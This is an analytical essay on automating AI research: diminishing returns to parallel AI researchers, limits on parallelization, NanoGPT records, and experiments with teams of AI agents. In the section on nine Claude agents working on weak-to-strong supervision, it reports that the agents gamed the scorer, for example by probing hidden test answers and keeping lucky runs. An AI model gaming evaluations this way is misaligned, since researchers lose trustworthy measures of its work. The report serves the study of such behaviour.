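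AI may also change the best size for a team of people. In Fourie's model in *AI and the Research Team*, AI makes research cheaper to carry out, so laboratories take on more of it, but AI also takes over routine tasks from team members. The model's team size may therefore rise for a while and then fall as AI improves. This could explain why researchers who use AI tend to work in larger teams even though mathematicians working alone now get research-grade results with its help.

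### The values that forecasters use

Forecasts of AI progress mostly use values of λ between about 0.4 and 1. In a 2023 model of how AI might take over economic work, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, set λ at 0.7. With that value, doubling a company's staff helps as much as making its existing staff 1.6 times as fast. Lowering λ to 0.1 delays full automation in the model by two to five years, depending on the other settings. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, also allows for diminishing returns to parallel labour.

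| λ | What the value rests on | Pace with 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average of statistical studies, probably lowered by poor data | 4 |
| 0.3 | Greenblatt and Lifland's judgement for growth from 4,000 to 200,000 staff | 8 |
| 0.4 | A harsh case, loosely based on studies of software engineering | 16 |
| 0.5 | A round number near the middle | 32 |
| 0.7 | Davidson's 2023 model; Greenblatt and Lifland's judgement for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff | 126 |
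| 1 | Romer's assumption that nothing is lost | 1,000 |
| 1.4 | Average for three fields of AI research, probably raised by growth in computing power | 16,000 |

The values from 0.3 to 0.7 are mainly judgements. They are plausible for a company that grows tenfold, but nobody has data on a research organisation that grew a thousandfold in a few years.

### The same labour as copies or as speed

Suppose λ is 0.5 and experiments never hold anyone up. If a company multiplies its number of researchers by c and makes each one s times as fast, its progress becomes s × c^0.5 times as fast. A thousandfold increase in labour then makes progress about 32 times as fast if it all comes from extra copies, 100 times as fast if it comes from a hundredfold increase in copies and a tenfold increase in speed, and 1,000 times as fast if it all comes from speed.

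The λ penalty doesn't apply to speed, so speed's advantage shrinks as λ rises. At λ = 0.7, the all-copies option gives 126 and the mixed option 251, while the all-speed option still gives 1,000.

The workforce of 20 million that Chan and colleagues estimate would combine more researchers with faster ones. By their measure, a copy that writes 61 tokens a second around the clock does about ten researcher-days of work per day, so the company would have about two million copies, each ten times as fast as a person. That is 500 times as many researchers as a human staff of 4,000. With λ at 0.5, progress would be about 220 times as fast if experiments imposed no limit. Twenty million copies at human speed would make it only about 70 times as fast.

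But a company shouldn't always buy more speed, because near the limits of the hardware extra speed costs far more than extra copies. In Erdil's example, 48 H100s could run 348 copies at 61 tokens a second or one copy at 122. With λ at 0.5, the 348 copies together make progress about 19 times as fast as a single copy at 61 tokens a second, while the one fast copy is only twice as fast. The fast copy would be the better choice only if λ were below about 0.12.

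A similar calculation applies to a company that starts from the setup that runs the 348 copies. On Erdil's assumptions about what customers pay for speed, doubling the speed cuts total output to an eighth or less, and so cuts the number of copies to a sixteenth or less. If λ is 0.5, losing those copies makes research at least four times slower and the extra speed makes it twice as fast, so progress falls by at least half. The company breaks even only if λ is 0.25 or less. Speed is therefore most valuable when gaining it doesn't mean losing many copies, for instance when it comes from a better chip or a smaller model that is just as able.

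### A ceiling on useful researchers

All these figures are calculated with the same λ however many researchers there are, but the example of the 100 ideas suggests that λ falls as researchers are added. In that example, λ is about 0.93 when the number of researchers doubles from 10 to 20, and 0.45 when it doubles from 100 to 200. With more than a thousand researchers, λ is close to 0, because somebody has already tried nearly every idea.

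Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that no constant λ can hold without limit. He imagines engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and more engineers could contribute. The number of useful engineers therefore depends on their tools.

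Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. The term covers whatever helps researchers divide their work, do it side by side and combine the results, including Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. In his model, whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, limits the amount of useful research at any moment. Ho and Whitfill describe an earlier version, which changes Jones's equation so that research effort and the current level of software are poor substitutes for each other (σ below 1). Even a very large number of researchers then can't make up for primitive software.

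A company also could not avoid the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell considers models with ten trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1. There are 2 to the power of ten trillion such models, and just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

In practice he sees two limits on AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments. More chips allow more training runs in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a single run. The other is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine what they find.

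AI systems should be much better at coordinating than people are. New copies can start with the same parameters and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could cause a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. But the workforce might soon grow to this new limit. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, efficiency gains at the present pace would multiply the number of AI researchers a hundredfold within months or years. Even if the switch to AI raised the limit a hundredfold, the workforce would reach it in about that time.

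The outcome then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the ceiling never matters and the older models are right. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than steady growth requires, progress still accelerates, but more gradually. In Trammell's third case, it improves just fast enough to sustain steady growth, and automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

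A simplified numerical example shows how much depends on small differences between the cases. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to N^0.6 / A^0.4, where N is the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If N doubles every time A doubles, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%, and growth becomes ten times as fast after about 17 doublings. If N rises only 1.74-fold with each doubling of A, the growth rate rises by 6% each time, and a tenfold increase takes about 42 doublings. If N rises 1.59-fold, the growth rate doesn't change. According to Trammell, hardly anyone has studied which of these cases applies to AI research, and he doesn't claim that the ceiling will necessarily delay or prevent an explosion.

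### How near is the ceiling?

Few people defend a constant λ at the extremes. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Davidson, accept that the standard equations may fail for extremely large amounts of labour. Economists have tested these equations on research that grew by a few per cent a year, much more slowly than it could grow under full automation.

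Davidson had earlier considered and mostly rejected a similar limit, in which the benefits of extra effort level off because experiments have to run in sequence. He argued that if the same limit applied to other sciences, more research would become useless beyond some point, and that this has never happened. It would also be suspiciously convenient for the benefits to level off just above the present level. They must still rise steeply up to that level, because a company whose researchers thought ten times more slowly than OpenAI's would surely make much less progress. He also expected AI researchers to find better and faster experiments, though he accepted that waiting for one experiment after another would slow them to some extent.

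Trammell's account of history offers a reply to the first of these points. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept ahead of the research workforce, so researchers were normally what was scarce. If so, no field would have reached its ceiling, and the lack of a visible ceiling in the record is weak evidence about a workforce that grows a thousandfold. The argument from coincidence is much stronger against a ceiling just above the present level than against one a hundred or a thousand times higher, which a workforce of 20 million might still reach. Many better experiments would count as parallelization technology in Trammell's model, so the disagreement there is about how quickly AI researchers could develop them.

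### Could the NanoGPT records have come all at once?

The NanoGPT speedrun is one small area of AI research with a public history detailed enough to examine. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight H100s. METR classified 77 successive records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

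In the full paper on his model, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell suggests using this history to measure how much the improvements depend on each other. If two changes each cut training time by 10% alone and by 19% together, neither depends on the other, and two people could have found them on the same day. If one change does nothing until the other is in place, anyone who tried it on the old code would have discarded it.

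METR's classification gives some clues about this, though it doesn't test it. Ideas that contributors took directly from published papers and software account for a 6.7-fold speedup, ideas they adapted for a threefold one, and those they invented for a 1.6-fold one. Ideas taken directly thus account for more than half of the progress, measured in doublings. Many of them, such as standard improvements to how a model keeps track of word order, already existed when the competition began, so a larger group could have tried them side by side in the first few weeks.

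Other records had to wait for work outside the competition. The twelfth record was 30% faster mainly because its author adopted FlexAttention, a software tool that had just come out, and extra contributors couldn't have used it any earlier. The sixty-second combined a method from 2017 with ideas from a recent design by DeepSeek. An AI system called Station found a bug that had kept one of the program's settings from taking effect for months. A larger group might have noticed that bug sooner.

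Tuning settings depends more clearly on the order in which changes are made. When METR had AI agents continue from the seventy-eighth record, most of one agent's confirmed gain came from cutting the planned training from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and giving the last stage a larger share. Such an adjustment suits the current program, and someone may have to redo it after the next large change.

A shortage of labour seems to have held progress back at least as much as the need to take steps in order. METR estimates that the first 82 records, up to April 2026, took about 1,650 hours of work, which one person working full time could do in ten months, but the competition took almost two years. The estimate leaves out much of the background reading and discussion, so the true total is higher. Two leading contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed, including about 20 hours of tinkering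 before one record showed any sign of working. Several people could have shared this kind of search.

Progress was also uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months. We would expect this pattern if contributors' attention came and went, but a single idea that made others possible could also produce it.

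Adding contributors of average productivity might not have helped much. Ten of the 38 people who had contributed by April 2026 produced 90% of the total speedup, so they averaged about 25 times as much each as the other 28. Some of that gap must reflect how much time people spent, but a company could avoid the part that reflects ability by copying one of the ten.

This research is also unusually easy to speed up because the model is small. No training run took longer than 45 minutes, so even if each of the 82 records had depended on the one before, testing each one once would have taken less than three days. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, and 82 of those in a row would take about 20 years. Companies therefore test most ideas on smaller models, but they can't be sure that everything they learn will carry over to larger ones.

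Someone could measure how independent the improvements are by adding each of the 77 changes to the original program on its own and comparing the product of the individual gains with the actual 31-fold speedup. Testing every pair would take another 2,926 experiments, which is feasible with a model this small, while testing every combination would take about 150 sextillion. Even a perfect match would leave some doubt, because one contributor may have thought of a change only after seeing another's, even if the two changes work separately. A more direct test, which Trammell also proposes, is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and see at what size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

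## How well do copies of one AI divide research between them?

A company with spare chips can give the same problem to many copies of a model and let each copy work alone. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts would solve a problem 63% of the time with 100 attempts, and almost always with 1,000.

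This calculation treats every problem as equally hard. Suppose that half the problems are impossible for the model and that it succeeds in 2% of its attempts at the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts now solve only about 43% of the problems (87% of the possible half), and no number of attempts will solve more than 50%. A forecast based on the average alone can therefore overstate what extra copies will achieve.

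Real problems look more like the uneven case. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make 64 separate attempts at each of 25 small computer games whose rules the player has to work out. About 0.5% of the attempts solved a game. The best of five attempts solved 2.2% of the games on average, the best of 13 solved 4.7%, and the best of 33 solved 8.1%. If all the games had been equally hard, 33 attempts would have solved 15%. But all the successes came on the same three games, so all 64 attempts solved only 12%. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily.

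Many research tasks produce a score rather than a success or failure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, about 100 times on each of 12 such tasks, which ranged from speeding up code for chips to writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Each run lasted 12 hours. The first 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that 100 agents did.

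We should expect this levelling off if scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of n attempts is then roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), which rises very slowly with n. More exactly, the expected best is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. Extra attempts add least when a model is consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, scored well on these tasks but varied little from run to run, so running it again added little.

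### Picking the winner

Extra attempts help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. Suppose a model is right in 1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. A computer can check a formal proof or time a program almost without error, but it can't so easily check whether a training method tested on small models will also work on large ones.

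In one part of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) split a fixed token budget among several copies that worked alone, then joined their answers without checking them. These groups succeeded in 37% of tasks on average, while one agent with the whole budget succeeded in 47%.

### Nine copies on one research problem

Copies can do more than repeat each other's attempts if they share results as they work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of the difficulty people may face in supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The strong model had four billion parameters and the weak one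 half a billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

The score, called the performance gap recovered, is 0 if the trained strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would give 80%, a model that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

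Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, after about 800 agent-hours. Their work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two people would have worked about 110 hours in total if they kept to eight-hour days, and they tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited solutions to the scoring server, so they could select ones that happened to suit the test data. Results on tasks the agents had not worked on are a fairer guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced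 performance on coding. The best method was therefore a real advance for these small models, though a less general one than a reader might infer from the 0.97.

Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without these suggestions. Those agents soon crowded into a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made slower progress and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human score. The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is 0 if all nine agents are working on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each is working on a different one. Entropy collapsed quickly among the agents without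 suggestions but stayed high among those with them.

More detailed instructions did not help. In smaller trials during development, progress became much slower when the researchers had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance. Most of the ideas used a few approaches, and many that sounded good failed in practice. A fixed workflow also did worse than none, because agents that could choose their own steps ran tests that needed little compute before committing to a full training run.

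The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to common storage. The researchers found that copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked better than giving agents a keyword search or a search tool on a remote server. With the copies, agents could browse and come across results they would not have known to look for. Copying everything is practical with nine agents, but not with thousands.

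The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the programs against tests and read off whether they worked.
- Some agents trained the same model many times with different random settings and kept the luckiest result.
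- Others worked out hidden test answers by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

One of the agents' methods then failed in a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The method estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects it using the strong model's own initial preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too faint to guide the corrections. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, since they only asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first. But they also found that the agents tended to exploit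 peculiarities of the models and data they were given. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence of how the 0.97 method would have done.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment gives this limited support because it always used nine agents, so it doesn't show how much better nine are than three. Extra agents also could not shorten a single training run, which took up to two hours. The nine agents needed different starting points to avoid pursuing similar ideas, and it may be hard to think of a thousand good ones.

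### Teams against single agents

To measure what teamwork itself adds, researchers have to hold the model, tools and budget fixed. Kim and colleagues did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent copies, peers that debate, workers under a coordinator, and a hybrid in which coordinated workers also talk to each other. The table gives average success rates.

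| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another follows news about its regulators and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, put the stones in place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages about this work.

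Averaged over all tasks and team types, teamwork changed performance by −0.3%. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a set of tasks, because there was less to gain and the coordination overhead stayed the same. That threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from just six sets of tasks.

The study is also known for finding that independent copies amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on records of what the agents wrote. They don't mean that the teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent copies failed 63% of the time, only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53% of the time. Teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. A coordinator can catch a mistake before it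 reaches the final answer, but in this study the overhead of communicating roughly cancelled out that benefit.

The budgets were very small for research. Each trial had about 4,800 tokens, so each member of a team of four had about 1,200, or roughly two pages of text. Park and colleagues gave their teams thousands of times as much and got very different results. Their agents had no manager or fixed roles, and shared a log of results and failures. Each was instructed to choose a different approach and to adopt another agent's only if it was clearly better.

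It would have taken 13 independent agents to solve as many of the 25 games as a team of three did, and 33 to match a team of five. Teams used more tokens per agent, but 33 independent agents would still have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as a team of five. Teams of five solved one game in 65% of their trials, though no single agent had solved it in 64 attempts. A game that looks impossible for one copy may therefore need several discoveries that a single copy rarely makes in the same run.

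Park and colleagues also tested whether one agent could use the extra moves just as well. On one of the games, a team of five solved the final level in 15% of trials and the best of five independent agents in about 8%, while a single agent allowed five times as many moves never solved it. But when five agents had to share the moves normally allowed to one, they did worse than one agent using them all. Teams have to put some effort into coordination before it helps, which would explain much of the difference from Kim and colleagues' results.

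The logs show how one copy's discovery can help another. In a three-hour contest to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible. Its program was too slow, and the score hardly improved for half an hour. A second agent read the description, wrote a faster version and extended it to try every orientation of each piece. A third changed the rule so that contact with the walls also counted. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents and a previous record of 0.894.

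In another task, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours trying to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Their program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human program and 3,160 for the best from four agents working independently. The team was behind for the first hour.

All these tasks have a reliable score, which lets an agent judge whether another agent's idea is worth adopting. But Park and colleagues found that two agents working together did no better than two working apart on a set of command-line tasks where feedback during the work was a poor guide to progress.

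Teams can also save time without producing better results. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run small organisations, in which one copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others. With eight hires, its score on a set of olympiad-level proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. But a single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the organisation's average gain across the tests. The organisation's main advantage was that it finished about three times sooner. It was also nearly twice as fast as eight independent copies followed by a selection step, which scored about the same. The organisation didn't help on coding tests.

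Nine agents cut the time only threefold, but that may still be worth paying for because hardware limits how fast any one copy can run. Teams of commercial AI agents building software show a similar trade-off. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared such teams with single agents, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

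### From ten agents to a hundred

A company with millions of copies needs to know how groups much larger than nine perform. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A group of that size can evidently do useful work on a problem whose solution can be checked, but we can't tell from this example whether 1,000 agents would have taken ten times as long or hardly any longer.

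Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they varied the number of agents on the same problem from 1 to 100. Their teams shared a forum and had no manager. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, scores rose at first but fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. On two of these tasks, a team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

The same 100 agents did much better when divided into ten separate teams of ten. The best of these small teams beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. Small teams also beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average. The gain was largest on the formal mathematics task, where the best independent agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55.

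The number of attempts helps to explain why. A hundred agents can make a hundred solo attempts or ten attempts in teams of ten. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is typically about one standard deviation lower than the best of a hundred, so teamwork has to raise the average score by more than that to be worthwhile. On a machine-learning task, the average rose from 52 for a single agent to 79 for a team, an increase of 2.3 standard deviations. A single team of 100 might also have a high average, but it would make only one attempt.

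The fall in scores between 64 and 100 agents may be partly due to the software. For the two largest team sizes, the forum's index listed only unread posts and the newest ones, so agents may have missed useful older results. That would fit Trammell's view that the number of useful researchers depends on their tools. Wang and colleagues also ran each large team only one to five times, so the exact size at which scores start to fall is uncertain.

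In most of the smaller tests, the gain from adding agents soon shrinks. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a system for long scientific experiments, reports that the largest team was never the best. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that gains continued when the extra agents helped plan the work. Two such helpers improved on a single agent by 3.2%, but sixteen improved on it by only 7.1%. Reports from agents that checked the work became less useful as the team grew. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), software teams used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, though this figure doesn't measure the quality of what they built.

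Results on managers are also mixed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager who assigned all the work, teams did worse than independent agents on the three tasks compared, because workers had to wait for the manager and could learn from each other only through it. In Zarov and colleagues' organisations, however, team leaders became more common during training, rising from about 1% to 11% of hires on software projects. Workers there could also post to shared channels and read each other's full records. Managers therefore seem to do the most harm when all information has to pass through them.

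Wang and colleagues also compared adding copies with adding time. On the machine-learning task, extending a single agent's session from six hours to twelve raised its average score by only 0.7 points, from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, at the same cost, raised it by 5.4 points. An agent that ran twice as fast would do about as much work in six hours as this one did in twelve, so on this task adding a second copy would have raised the score more than doubling the speed. The comparison covers one task and one small model, and stronger models may make better use of long sessions.

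Many copies of a cheap model can sometimes compete with fewer copies of a better one. Wang and colleagues could compare five GPT-5.6 Sol agents with teams of the small Qwen model at the same price on eight tasks, and the Qwen teams did better on four. On the formal mathematics task, one Sol agent beat one team of ten Qwen agents, but eight teams scored 52.0 against 47.9 for five Sol agents.

### What copies share

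Copies of a model are equally able, need no briefing and have no careers to protect. In the digit-recognition project, the other three agents abandoned their own designs within ten minutes of seeing a better one. Human researchers who had worked on an approach for months might not do that. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, though. Zarov and colleagues found that their trained agents' willingness to cooperate still varied with incentives and enforcement.

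The same readiness to agree can make a large team less useful. In one of Wang and colleagues' teams, six of eight agents resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Across the forum, agents agreed with a named colleague more than three times as often as they disagreed. This spreads good ideas quickly in a team of ten, but a team of a hundred can stop looking for alternatives too early. Studies of human groups have found the same pattern when everyone can see everyone else's work.

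Shared weights cause a further problem, because copies that learned from the same data are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose many copies each estimate how well an experiment will turn out, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n of their estimates is then only as accurate as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

estimates with independent errors. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred copies are worth about five independent forecasters, and a million copies are also worth about five. The same applies when copies review each other's arguments, since a reviewer may overlook the flaw that the author overlooked. An experiment or a computer-checked proof can expose such an error because it doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

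Prompting copies to differ has helped in several cases. Wen and colleagues' nine starting suggestions raised the final score by roughly half or more. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested teams of AI researchers and separated the effect of distinct roles from that of sharing results. In seven comparisons on speeding up code for chips, teams that had distinct roles and shared results produced code that ran in 1% to 34% less time than code from teams that only shared results, and in 2% to 28% less time than code from independent agents.

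Asking for variety doesn't always produce better ideas. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) gave copies of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, different personas and compared teams of three with teams of six. The larger teams' ideas were more novel but less useful, and about as creative overall. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026), expanding a team from two agents to eight had no clear effect on the novelty of its research ideas.

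Mixing different models in a team adds different points of view, but the weaker models' mistakes can easily outweigh that benefit. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Teams of peers scored two percentage points higher on average than teams made up of the stronger model alone, mostly thanks to the stronger member, while teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower.

Training has improved cooperation, but there is less evidence that it can make copies think differently. Zarov and colleagues' model gained from working as an organisation on 12 of 16 tests, while two models without this training scored lower on 12 of 16 when they used the same set-up. Training also raised the share of projects in which agents reviewed each other's work from 40% to 67%. But the agents all had the same weights and received the same reward, which was based on the group's result rather than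 the variety of its ideas, so they differed only in their instructions and in what they had read.

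## What does better thinking buy that speed and numbers do not?

Giving copies of a model different instructions changes where they start looking, but it doesn't make any of them cleverer. A company could instead put its computing power into a better model. The standard equation for research treats more copies and a better model alike, because it assumes that enough ordinary researchers can always replace a brilliant one.

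Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, if the equation is right, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of work an AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, so raising it is like hiring more researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that the AI can do at all. People have to do the rest, and those tasks limit the whole project. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited copies of an AI that can do half of all tasks would raise a human staff's research effort at most sixfold. If the AI could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

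This model explains why adding more copies can stop helping, but it assumes an AI either can or can't do each task. In the model, many weak copies can still match a strong one on any task they can do. If Radford's advantage lay in choosing slightly better experiments year after year, the model would not capture it.

### Converting ability into copies

Tom Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius, but he thinks the standard equation can still give the right answer. Once AI does the research, he expects most of the progress to come from cleverer AI researchers rather than from extra copies or faster ones. To include cleverer researchers in the equation, he converts each gain in ability into an equivalent number of copies.

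In Davidson's example, a researcher who is one standard deviation more productive than average is worth three average researchers, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. One standard deviation of ability therefore also makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Davidson assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the speed by another 1.5. A researcher who makes progress ten times as fast would then be 5.7 standard deviations above average, and equivalent in the equation to about 500 average researchers.

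Five hundred real people of average ability might never do what the genius does. Davidson answers that the equation will still predict the right pace if the first step is worth 1.5 and each later step is worth the same. He concedes that no λ could stay constant for extremely large numbers of real copies. But most of the "copies" in his calculation stand for better thinking, and he hopes that the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out. The method becomes misleading if someone uses it to conclude that a company could get the genius's tenfold speedup by buying chips for 500 average copies.

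The size of each step is also uncertain. Davidson's central estimate is that a tenfold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) yields a model that does research four times as fast. Another of his calculations gave a factor of only 2.2. It was based on a survey of researchers at AI companies, who thought that replacing a staff of median researchers with top ones would make the staff 6.25 times as productive.

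Doubling effective training compute speeds up research by a factor of 1.52 on the first estimate and 1.27 on the second. Doubling the number of copies, with λ at 0.5, speeds it up by a factor of 1.41. So a company should build the better model if the first estimate is right, and run more copies of the old one if the second is. The second conclusion looks wrong to Davidson, but his only evidence against it is intuition.

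### Fewer wasted experiments

Better judgement can save experiments by putting the promising ones first. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, describe research as a search down a ranked list. The researcher estimates each candidate's probability of success, q, and tests the most likely candidate first. If a success is worth 1 and a test costs c, the researcher continues until something works or until the next candidate's q is lower than c. The probability of finding a success within z tests is

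1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_z)

Suppose there are 20 candidate training methods, and on average one of them works. A researcher who can't tell them apart gives each a 5% chance. Testing them one by one and stopping at the first success, this researcher has a 64% chance of finding a method that works and runs 12.8 tests on average. A better judge might see that only five have any chance, at 20% each, and would then succeed 67% of the time and run 3.4 tests on average. If each test takes two weeks, the average search takes about seven weeks instead of 26.

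Thinking faster would not shorten the tests. A team of 20 could run all the tests at once and finish in two weeks, but it would use six times as much experiment compute as the better judge. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a team testing in parallel can't stop at the first success. They also show that faster tests help one-at-a-time testing more than parallel testing. A laboratory with slow tests may therefore do best to run many at once, while one with fast tests relies more on choosing the next test well.

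Even a perfect judge has to run one test to confirm a success, so better judgement could cut the number of tests in this example by a factor of about 13 at most. Better predictions can also make more candidates worth testing. If this yields good candidates faster than a laboratory can test them, the laboratory's capacity sets the pace.

### New ideas and better problems

A better researcher might also think of a candidate that nobody else would have. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because we rarely know whether someone else would have had the same idea a few years later. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. The loss of one great scientist would only have delayed ideas like these. The list doesn't cover ideas that only one person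 ever had, or those that nobody has had yet.

Choosing a better problem depends on what an answer would be worth as well as on the chance of finding one. Agrawal and colleagues extend their model to this case using a result by the economist Martin Weitzman. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of a payoff of 10 and another has a 50% chance of a payoff of 2. Both are worth 1 on average, but if the tests are equally cheap, the researcher should try the riskier project first. If it succeeds, the other test is no longer needed, whereas the riskier project would still be worth trying after a success on the safer one. To use this rule, a researcher has to estimate the value of answers that nobody has yet, and it may take years to learn whether the estimate was right.

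### How unequal are researchers?

Scientists differ greatly in how many papers they publish. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every hundred authors with one paper there was about one with ten. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that this is because publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a result and writing it up, and a weakness in any of them reduces the value of the others. If output is proportional to the product of these abilities, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight abilities will publish about 26 times as much.

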